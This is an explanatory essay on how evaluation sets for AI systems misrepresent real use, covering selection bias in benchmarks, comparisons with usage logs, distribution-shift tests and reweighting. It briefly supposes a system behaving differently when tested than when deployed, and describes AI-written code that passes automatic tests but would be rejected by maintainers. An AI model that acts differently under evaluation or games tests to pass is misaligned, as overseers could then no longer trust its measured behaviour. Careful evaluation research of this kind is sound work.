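Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, which its designers selected based on how AI models answered them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. Every model had to get a question wrong if it had a short exact answer, and at most one could get it right if it was multiple choice. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, who rejected most of them.

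In early 2025, the models used to filter the questions scored between 2.7 and 8.0 percent on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues say that such low scores are "partially by design". But the questions were also hard for the models of the time, since Grok 2, which wasn't used in the filter, scored only 3.0 percent. Phan and colleagues expected scores to rise quickly and thought models could plausibly exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025. A score on the exam doesn't estimate how often a model answers users correctly, because the designers removed questions that models could already answer, and users ask many questions of that kind.

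Choosing requests that an older model failed can also make a new model look better than it is, as we saw with OpenAI's challenging prompts. Suppose the old and new models each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 requests, with 40 failures in common. If designers build a set from the old model's 100 failures, the old model gets none right and the new one gets 60 right, although the two are equally reliable on the full 1,000.

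The filtering models got a few questions right when they took the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute this mainly to randomness in the models' answers. A model that answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time will probably fail a single attempt, so the question may pass the filter, but the model still has a 30 percent chance of answering it correctly on the next attempt. Any set that designers select on a single noisy result will look somewhat different when measured again.

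### Why designers leave out ordinary requests

Designers who want to compare models have a good reason to choose difficult questions. Suppose two models always answer 90 percent of requests correctly, and on the remaining 10 percent one model is right half the time and the other 60 percent of the time. A representative set of 1,000 requests would include only about 100 difficult ones. The better model would be ahead by about 10 correct answers, but chance typically changes the gap by about 7, so the set could easily fail to show which model is better. With 1,000 difficult requests, the expected gap is 100 answers and the chance variation is about 22. The difficult set is much better for ranking the models, but it would show failure rates of 50 and 40 percent when the real rates in deployment are 5 and 4 percent.

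Easy questions also become less informative as models improve. Phan and colleagues built their exam because leading models already scored over 90 percent on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

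The need to grade answers restricts the choice further. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions, requests for proofs or explanations, and anything that depends on personal opinion, so that a program can check the answers against a key. Users often want an explanation, advice or a draft, for which there is no single correct answer. A set made of gradable questions therefore leaves out much of what people use chatbots for, however many subjects it covers.

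The organisers also banned questions about weapons of mass destruction. The ban is sensible for a set that anyone can download, but some users ask about such weapons, and those conversations may matter more to a developer than thousands of harmless ones. A stress test also needs difficult cases.

### Reused and published questions

Reusing an old set saves work, and about 40 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed were built at least partly this way. The new set then reflects choices that someone else made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable by hand. A model's score on AIME questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

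Published questions have another problem, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and that text may include the questions and their answers. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 percent of questions of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to 20 percent of the questions in the test. Its score will be

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent.

The extra 8 points would disappear on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues think scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are probably inflated in this way, because models did significantly worse on similar new problems written by other researchers. This can happen even if developers act in good faith. Phan and colleagues kept some of their questions private to check for it. Cosmologists don't have this problem, since galaxies don't change when astronomers publish a catalogue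 of them.

Developers can also fit their models to a published test without training on it. If they try many designs and keep whichever scores highest, some of the gain may come from quirks of that test.

### A rebuilt test set that was accidentally harder

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this kind of overfitting on ImageNet, a collection of photographs for image-recognition models to label. Developers had competed on the same test photographs for almost a decade. The researchers built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions.

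The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83 to 72 percent. With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

Overfitting was an unlikely explanation too. Later models had more opportunity to overfit, so they should have lost more accuracy on the new photographs, but they tended to lose slightly less. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and found that they could almost exactly reproduce the original scores by using only the easiest candidates.

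They had tried to keep the new photographs as difficult as the originals. For each photograph, they measured the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object in question, then chose new photographs whose shares matched those of the originals. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to this step.

Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so chance affected each measured share. The ImageNet photographs had already been selected for clarity, while the new candidates came from a pool that was probably less clear on average. If a photograph from each group had a measured share of 75 percent, the new one's share was more likely to be too high by chance and the ImageNet one's too low, so the new photograph was probably harder to recognise.

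Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in the first pile always land heads, and those in the second are fair. If we flip each coin ten times, about one in 1,024 of the fair coins will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

To test their explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again. The new photographs had a slightly higher average share than the old ones in the original measurements, 73 percent against 71, but a lower one in the new measurements, 81 percent against 85. Correcting for the bias accounted for about 8 points of the average drop of 11.7 points and left 3.6 points unexplained, give or take 1.5.

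Recht and colleagues followed a documented procedure and controlled for difficulty, but models still scored more than ten points lower on their set. Most designers of evaluation sets have no earlier set to match and no measurement of how hard real requests are, so their scores could easily be further off. The ranking of models barely changed, which is more encouraging for people who only want to know which model is best.

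### Sampling work by occupation

OpenAI used a more systematic procedure for *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used US economic statistics to identify the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of the country's GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings, provided that at least 60 percent of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations.

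Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They classified the tasks using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people in each occupation do. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

Anyone can therefore see which occupations the set covers and why. But the professionals chose which of their tasks to submit, and may have preferred those that were interesting or easy to explain. OpenAI didn't draw the tasks at random from a record of people's work, and it aimed for the same number in each occupation, however many people work in it. These choices affect the score, because models did much better in some occupations than in others, and worse on tasks that take people longer.

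Coverage is hard to judge because it depends on how finely we divide the work. The 220 tasks OpenAI has published involve 71 percent of the skills in O*NET and 63 percent of its broad work activities, but only 14 percent of specific tasks (208 of 1,470). Experts rated the tasks in the full set an average of 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness. But they rated each task separately, and a set of typical tasks can still leave out most of what an occupation involves.

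Patwardhan and colleagues say they excluded physical work and tasks that need personal data, specialised company software or communication between people. The prompts also give the model all the context it needs, whereas people at work often have to figure out what the task is. When the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

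Adding more tasks would require a lot of expert time. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average, and an expert needed over an hour to grade each comparison between a model's work and a human's.

Even a perfect sample of professional work might be a poor sample of deployment. Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately included work for which people are only beginning to use AI. That makes sense for anticipating how AI could affect the economy, but to predict next month's failure rate, a developer needs to know what users will ask that month.

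### Why a larger set can be just as wrong

Designers might hope to make up for poor selection by collecting more items. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why this usually fails. When we take a sample from a finite population, the difference between the sample's average and the population's average is exactly

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity we are measuring, and *ρ* is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. If we are measuring failures, *ρ* is positive when failed conversations are more likely than others to be in the sample.

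Suppose users have 100 million conversations with an assistant, and it fails in 2 percent of them. The developer collects 1 million of the conversations, and *ρ* is 0.005. Then *f* is 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and *σ* is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. The error is

0.005 × 9.95 × 0.14 = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

The developer would measure a failure rate of 2.7 percent, a third too high. The usual standard error for a million conversations is about 0.02 percentage points, so the wrong estimate would look very precise.

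A random sample of about 400 conversations would typically be off by the same amount, because 0.14/√400 is also 0.007. In this sense, the million conversations are worth about 400 drawn at random. The table shows how quickly their value falls as the correlation grows:

| Correlation | Error (percentage points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 10,000 |
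| 0.005 | 0.7 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 4 |

In this example, even a correlation of 0.005 means that a failed conversation was about 1.4 times as likely as a successful one to be in the sample. That could easily happen if the developer collects conversations partly from users' complaints. If the developer collected 10 million conversations with the same bias toward failures, the measured rate would still be 2.7 percent, but the error bar would shrink to a third of its size. Meng warns that more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate in this way.

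Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no better than answers from about 400 people chosen at random.

The formula applies to an evaluation set only if its items come from the population of real requests. Questions that designers invented were never part of that population, so the correlation is undefined for them. The formula also assumes that we record each outcome correctly, which would not be true if the system behaved differently when tested.

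The correlation is also impossible to estimate from the sample alone, because the sample contains nothing unselected for comparison. Meng could calculate it for the election only because officials later counted the votes.

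## Sampling real use and comparing the evaluation set with it

Nobody counts everything that users ask an AI system, but a developer can compare the evaluation set with a random sample of real conversations. The developer needs to check the sample first, because logs of real use have selection functions too.

### What developers' logs leave out

Developers have the fullest records of use, but they rarely analyse all of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. The researchers excluded many conversations and sampled at random from the rest. They used data only from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and left out Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history.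 They also excluded OpenAI's employees, organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that reaches the models through OpenAI's API, and the coding agent Codex. Conversations with attached files were missing too, because the researchers' software couldn't process them.

The missing conversations probably differ from the rest. People may choose a Temporary Chat for a subject they want to keep private, and someone who attaches a contract wants a different kind of help from someone who types a quick question. The effect on a measured failure rate is

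real rate − measured rate = share excluded × (failure rate of excluded conversations − failure rate of included ones)

Suppose a log leaves out 20 percent of conversations, and the system fails in 3 percent of the omitted conversations and 1 percent of the logged ones. The measured failure rate is then 1 percent, but the real rate is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 percentage points higher, or 1.4 percent. A longer log with the same exclusions would have the same error.

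A developer usually doesn't know the failure rate of the excluded conversations, but even a rough limit on it helps. If that failure rate is certainly no more than 5 percent, the real overall rate must be between 0.8 and 1.8 percent. The developer can also make a narrower claim, as Williams and colleagues do when they describe their estimates as most representative of the filtered traffic.

### Summaries and public logs

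Outsiders can't usually read private logs, and developers have promised their users some privacy. Anthropic's tool Clio uses AI to group conversations by topic, so analysts can study the groups without reading the conversations. It hides groups below a minimum size to protect users, which also hides rare topics.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a trial in which three outside research groups each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and the mistake is hard to catch because nobody can check the categories against the conversations.

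The groups therefore tested their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, where they could check the answers themselves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explain that WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish anonymised transcripts. People with something sensitive to discuss had good reason to use another service. In a random sample of roughly 100,000 conversations, about 67 percent had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. WildChat also contains little of the long, multi-step work that people now give to AI agents.

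Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations.

Newer public logs also have selection problems. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from links that users had made public. People presumably share the conversations they find unusually funny, impressive or alarming. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports on the AI Observatory, which pools seven datasets to give researchers a source that doesn't depend on the companies. It has 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models. Pooling makes the data more varied but not a fair sample, because the mix depends on how many conversations each dataset contributed.

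### What people use AI for

The table shows the main uses that three studies found:

| Source of conversations | Main uses |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Practical guidance 28.3%, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3%, programming 4.2% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, code and technical work about a sixth |
| WildChat, 2023–24 | Creative writing and roleplay 21%, homework 18%, search and other questions 17%, work 15%, coding 7% |

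*What ChatGPT Users Want* and Gizmodo report the ChatGPT figures from OpenAI's study of 1.58 million messages. Anthropic (2026) published the Claude figures in its June Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its products. Cowork is Anthropic's product for longer tasks. Willison (2024) quotes the WildChat figures from a Washington Post analysis. That analysis covered only 458 queries, so chance alone could change the largest share by about two percentage points.

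Guidance, writing and information-seeking were still ChatGPT's leading uses in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Multimedia, such as making and analysing images, was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8 percent of messages. Google has published an even larger study, which covers 15 million conversations in 140 languages, according to Nordqvist's *What Google's new AI study tells us* (2026).

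Computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30 percent of Claude's use, while programming makes up 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages. Claude probably attracts more programmers, but the studies also cover different products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out Codex and enterprise accounts, and OpenAI says it therefore likely underrepresents business and technical use.

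The companies also sort conversations differently. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three studies that used language models to match conversations to O*NET, the database of work activities that OpenAI also used for GDPval. Anthropic grouped O*NET's specific tasks into its own hierarchy, while Microsoft and OpenAI matched conversations to broader activities. Differences in the shares of conversations that the companies report may therefore come from their categories.

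Usage shares also depend on whether we count messages, as OpenAI does in its usage studies, or conversations, as Anthropic does. If 90 conversations have 2 messages each and 10 have 50, the long ones are 10 percent of conversations but 74 percent of messages. We need shares of conversations to estimate how many conversations go wrong.

Use also changes from day to day. Personal conversations rise from about 35 percent of Claude chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A log from one week in April would represent summer use poorly, however many conversations it contained.

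### Comparing shares by kind of task

The simplest comparison is to sort the evaluation set and the sample of real use into the same kinds of task, using the same instructions for both. Suppose we do this with 1,000 items from each:

| Kind of request | Evaluation set | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 10% |
| Factual questions | 35% | 25% |
| Writing | 15% | 30% |
| Personal advice | 5% | 30% |
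| Other | 5% | 5% |

The standard error of a 30 percent share in a sample of 1,000 is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. To summarise them in one number, we can add up the sizes of the differences and halve the total: (30 + 10 + 15 + 25 + 0)/2 = 40 percent. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. To make the two mixes match, we would have to replace 40 percent of the test items with items of other kinds.

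Some gaps are obvious without calculation. GDPval contains only professional tasks, so it doesn't cover the personal conversations that make up over a third of Claude chat and Cowork use.

The evaluation set and the sample of real use can have the same share of each kind of task and still differ greatly. For example, coding might make up 10 percent of both, but the test items might be short puzzles while users ask for help with large, badly documented programs. We could divide coding into narrower kinds, but each kind would then have fewer items, and we would have to guess which divisions matter.

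### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A classifier can detect differences that we didn't think to name. We label each item by the set it came from, train the classifier to predict the label, and test it on items left out of training. If the two sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can be right more than half the time in the long run.

Suppose the classifier is right 62 percent of the time on 1,000 held-out items from each set. If it were guessing, the standard error over 2,000 items would be

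√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

The result is 12 points above chance, which is over 10 standard errors, so the sets almost certainly differ.

Related items can make the result misleading. If one template produced ten test questions and some are in the training data, the classifier can recognise the others without learning anything general about the set. We should therefore keep all the items from one template or user on the same side of the split. The standard error should also allow for the grouping. With the design effect of 3.7 from the earlier example of questions about texts, it would nearly double, and 62 percent would be about 5.6 standard errors above chance.

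We can also use the accuracy to estimate how much the sets differ. The best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the total variation distance between the sets. An accuracy of 62 percent therefore implies a distance of about 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 24 percent, though the true distance may be larger because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. For the same reason, an accuracy of 50 percent doesn't prove that the sets match.

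A language model can also act as the classifier. Williams and colleagues showed a model a real ending and a simulated ending to the same coding session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 49.5 percent of the time, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

When a classifier does succeed, reading the items it was most confident about may show that it relied on typing errors, length or the layout of exam questions. We can then remove those clues, retrain it and see whether any difference remains.

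### Kernel and nearest-neighbour tests

Other tests need no training, but they need a way to measure the distance between texts. An embedding model provides one by turning each text into a long list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. We can treat each list as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

A kernel is a formula that turns the distance between two positions into a similarity, such as 1 for identical texts and nearly 0 for very different ones. To run a kernel test, we average the similarity over many pairs and calculate

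difference = similarity within the evaluation set + similarity within real use − 2 × similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to 0. If the averages are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, the result is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.44 = 0.06.

To see whether chance could produce 0.06, we pool all the items, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and repeat the calculation. After 1,000 such shuffles, we know how large the result tends to be when there is no real difference. If only three shuffles give 0.06 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

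In a nearest-neighbour test, we mix equal numbers of items from the two sets and find the item closest to each one. If the sets match, about half of these neighbours should come from the same set as the item. If 65 percent do, the sets occupy partly different regions. Shuffling the set labels and recounting shows how much of the excess could be chance.

An evaluation set made from templates will tend to fail the nearest-neighbour test even if its topics match real use, because an item's closest neighbour will usually be another item from the same template. This failure is a useful warning, since near-copies add little independent evidence.

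The kernel and nearest-neighbour tests can use every item, because they don't set any aside for training. But they depend on the embedding to give weight to the right features, whereas a classifier can learn which ones separate the sets.

### Looking for use that no test item resembles

A single result for the whole set can hide a small region of use that the designers missed. We can look for such regions by measuring the distance from each real conversation to the nearest test item, then reading the conversations that are farthest away.

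Unusual requests are far from almost everything, so even a fair sample would miss some of them, and we need to know how many. Suppose the evaluation set has 1,000 items. We set aside 1,000 randomly chosen real conversations as a reference sample, then check whether each remaining conversation has a close match in either set. If 4 percent have no reference conversation within a chosen radius but 20 percent have no test item within it, the evaluation set misses far more of real use than a random sample of the same size would.

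We can also count the items within the radius. If a conversation has 12 neighbours in the reference sample but only 3 in the evaluation set, the scaled count is 3/12 = 0.25, so the set has a quarter of the items we would expect there from a fair sample. This is the closest counterpart to cosmologists' counts in spheres, with the reference sample in place of the random catalogue. It illustrates the idea but is not an established test.

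Cosmologists can measure the distance between galaxies in megaparsecs, but text has no natural equivalent. One embedding might place a request to translate a suicide note close to a request to translate a menu because both involve translation, while another might place them far apart because the subjects differ, and neither would be wrong. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by 8 in three dimensions but by about 10³⁰ in a hundred, so the counts can jump from almost nothing to almost everything over a narrow range of radii. We therefore shouldn't expect to find a homogeneity scale for text. A gap is more convincing if it appears with several embeddings and radii, and if people who read the conversations agree that the evaluation set has nothing like them.

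No evaluation set can cover every kind of request. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that the number of items needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If requests vary in three ways, with ten levels of each, there are 1,000 combinations, and with six ways there are a million. A log of real use helps because it records which combinations people ask for.

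Direct comparisons between benchmark coverage and real use seem rare. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) instead compares benchmarks with a list of skills, and finds that MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and Humanity's Last Exam have few or no tasks in several areas of machine learning. The tasks in the paper's own benchmarks are spread almost evenly over the list. Covering skills evenly helps find weaknesses, but it represents real use only if users need every skill equally often.

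*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model's internal activity to find concepts that a group of benchmarks rarely activates. These concepts matter for a deployment estimate only if users' requests activate them, so evaluators would have to apply the same measure to real conversations.

### Which differences affect the failure rate

A difference can be easy to detect and still harmless. Suppose users type in lower case with spelling mistakes, while the test prompts are neatly edited. A classifier might tell the two sets of prompts apart 95 percent of the time, but if the system handles both styles equally well, the failure rate is the same. WildChat differs from current ChatGPT use in age, length and subject, yet Sheahan and Carroll used it to predict failure rates to within about a factor of three on average.

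Differences in the mix of tasks matter only to the extent that the system's performance varies between tasks. In the table of shares above, the total variation distance was 40 percent. If the system's failure rate on every kind of task is between 1 and 3 percent, and it behaves the same way when tested and deployed, the difference in mix can change the overall failure rate by at most 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 percentage points. If the rates range from 1 to 30 percent, the limit is 11.6 points.

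A difference too small for a classifier to detect can matter much more. Suppose 0.5 percent of real conversations involve a medical emergency, the evaluation set has none, and everything else matches. The system fails in 40 percent of the emergencies and 0.1 percent of other conversations. Its real failure rate is

0.005 × 40 + 0.995 × 0.1 = 0.3 percent,

which is three times the rate on the evaluation set. Yet even a perfect classifier would be right only 50.25 percent of the time, because nearly all the conversations look like test items. With 2,000 held-out items, that is about a fifth of a standard error above chance. It would take about 160,000 items to raise it to two standard errors.

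The search for gaps is more likely to find the emergencies. A sample of 1,000 real conversations would contain about five, and each might stand out because no test item was close to it. Someone would still have to read those conversations and realise they were dangerous.

We can check whether the differences the classifier finds are related to failure. The classifier gives each held-out test item a score for how much it resembles real use, so we can sort the items by score and compare failure rates along the list. If the rate stays near 2 percent throughout, the features the classifier found probably don't matter much. If it rises from 1 percent among the least realistic items to 6 percent among the most realistic, the evaluation set probably makes the system look safer than it is.

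## Reweighting an evaluation set, and what reweighting cannot fix

If an evaluation set has too much coding and too little personal advice, the developer can still use it by reweighting, which means counting some test items more than others so that the mix of tasks matches deployment. Pollsters who have interviewed too few young people do the same when they count each one more heavily. Reweighting corrects a mix difference, which is a difference in how common each kind of task is. But if the system performs differently on the same kind of task when tested and when deployed, reweighting can't correct that within-kind difference.

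### Working out the weights

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test items, and has sorted both the items and a sample of real conversations into four kinds:

| Kind of request | Share of set | Share of use | Failure rate in test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 15% | 1% | 0.30 |
| Factual questions | 30% | 35% | 2% | 1.17 |
| Writing | 15% | 30% | 1% | 2.00 |
| Personal advice | 5% | 20% | 6% | 4.00 |

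In the raw failure rate, each kind counts in proportion to its share of the set:

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.55 percent.

If the system fails at the same rate on each kind in deployment, we can replace the shares of the set with the shares of use:

0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 6 = 2.35 percent.

We can get the same result by weighting each test item. If a kind of item has share *s* in the set and share *d* in deployment, giving each item of that kind a weight of *d*/*s* corrects its share to *s* × (*d*/*s*) = *d*. An advice item then counts as 0.20/0.05 = 4 items and a coding item as 0.15/0.50 = 0.3. The raw failure rate was about a third too low because half the set was coding, where the system rarely fails.

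Astronomers make a similar correction when they use random catalogues to allow for galaxies that a survey missed. But surveying a galaxy doesn't change it, whereas an AI system may do worse with real users than in a test.

### What reweighting costs

A reweighted set is less precise than its size suggests, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

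effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 1,000 weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to

500 × 0.3² + 300 × 1.17² + 150 × 2² + 50 × 4² ≈ 1,853,

so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,853, or about 540.

Even 540 is too high here, because the formula assumes that results vary equally for every kind, and the advice items have both the largest weights and the most variable results. The standard error calculated from each kind's own failure rate is 0.77 percentage points, about the same as for 390 random conversations. Three quarters of the variance comes from the 50 advice items, which include only three failures. A fourth failure would raise the measured rate for advice from 6 to 8 percent and the overall rate from 2.35 to 2.75 percent.

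The best remedy is to write more advice items. Another 150 would lower the standard error to about 0.51 points. Measuring the shares of use more precisely would help much less, because chance errors in shares estimated from a random sample of 1,000 conversations add a standard error of only about 0.06 points.

The shares can also go out of date. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a one-week sample in which 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the figure at over 5 percent on Election Day. If an assistant got 10 percent of these conversations wrong, they would add about 0.05 percentage points to its overall failure rate in the earlier week and about 0.5 on Election Day. A developer who kept using the earlier weights would miss the increase, even if the test measured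 the failure rate for every kind of request perfectly.

### Two conditions

Reweighting gives the right answer only if the evaluation set includes every kind of use and each kind has the same failure rate in testing as in deployment.

If the evaluation set has no items of some kind, that kind's weight would be its share of use divided by zero. A developer with no advice items might leave advice out and scale up the other three kinds. The estimate would then be (0.15 + 0.70 + 0.30)/0.80 = 1.44 percent, when the real rate is 2.35 percent. The developer can at least detect this problem, because the sample of real conversations shows that people ask for advice.

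A change in the failure rate within a kind is harder to notice. Suppose the system fails in 12 percent of real advice conversations instead of 6, and everything else is as before. The true failure rate is then

0.15 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 12 = 3.55 percent.

The raw score of 1.55 percent was 2.00 points too low. Reweighting recovers 0.80 points, the mix difference. The other 1.20 points are the within-kind difference, which remains no matter how accurately the developer measures the shares. OpenAI's researchers split the errors in their forecasts in a similar way.

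The split depends partly on the order of the steps. If we first changed the failure rate for advice and then the mix, we would attribute 0.30 points to the within-kind difference and 1.70 to the mix. Changing the mix first is more useful here because it shows how much error remains after reweighting.

Nobody can check the second condition using test items alone. The developer would have the same 50 advice items, three failures and weights whether real advice conversations failed at 6 percent or 12. To find out, the developer has to grade real conversations, or at least tests with real people, and compare the failure rates. Even then, small samples can hide a large difference. If the developer graded 200 real advice conversations, a gap of 6 points would have a standard error of about 4 points, mostly because the set has so few advice items. With 500 advice items and 500 real advice conversations,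 the standard error would be 1.8 points.

Some within-kind differences arise because the kinds are too broad. Suppose the system fails in 4 percent of everyday advice conversations and 24 percent of advice conversations with someone in crisis. If crises make up 10 percent of the advice items in the evaluation set and 40 percent of real advice conversations, the failure rate for advice is 6 percent in the evaluation set and 12 percent in deployment. Splitting advice into everyday and crisis conversations would turn the whole difference into a mix difference, which reweighting can correct.

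Dividing tasks into finer kinds doesn't help if the system does worse on the same task in deployment. Researchers at Princeton University ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs and report in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an AI agent can fail when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Real users also leave information out of their requests, ignore good answers and apply standards that an automatic grader doesn't check.

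### The same medical scenarios, with and without people

Some of the clearest evidence of a within-kind difference comes from a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

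The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| | Models alone (average) | People using the models |
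|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

These are evidently the figures behind the medical case mentioned earlier. The people and the models worked on the same ten scenarios, so a different mix of cases can't explain the gap.

The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, compared with 95 percent when the models were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the user left out important information in the first message, and only 7 of those users supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

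More accuracy was lost after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly better, at 39 percent, so people had trouble picking out the correct suggestions.

The size of the within-kind difference depends on what the evaluation set is supposed to predict. The drop is from 95 percent to about 69 percent for the chatbot's own replies, and to about a third for what patients conclude.

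Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. The researchers picked 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, but the scenarios they did well on were not the ones that real people did well on. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. With only ten scenarios per model, though, the trial can't rule out a moderate relationship between simulated and real results.

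The participants were also not ill. They read about symptoms, so they may have described them less fully than someone in pain would, and they had less reason to read the answers carefully. But a real patient may be frightened and not know which symptoms matter. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones.

The models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. A current model might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether they do.

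The trial's control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a correct condition, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which probably matters more to a patient. Bean and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say, on a web page about the trial, that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system, according to a review cited by Weidinger and colleagues.

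### Code that passes the tests

The same software fix can pass in testing and fail in deployment because it is judged by a different standard. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, then an automatic grader runs tests on it. In a real project, the fix would be a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can merge or send back.

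In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR mainly gave them fixes that had passed the tests and counted those that had failed as rejected.

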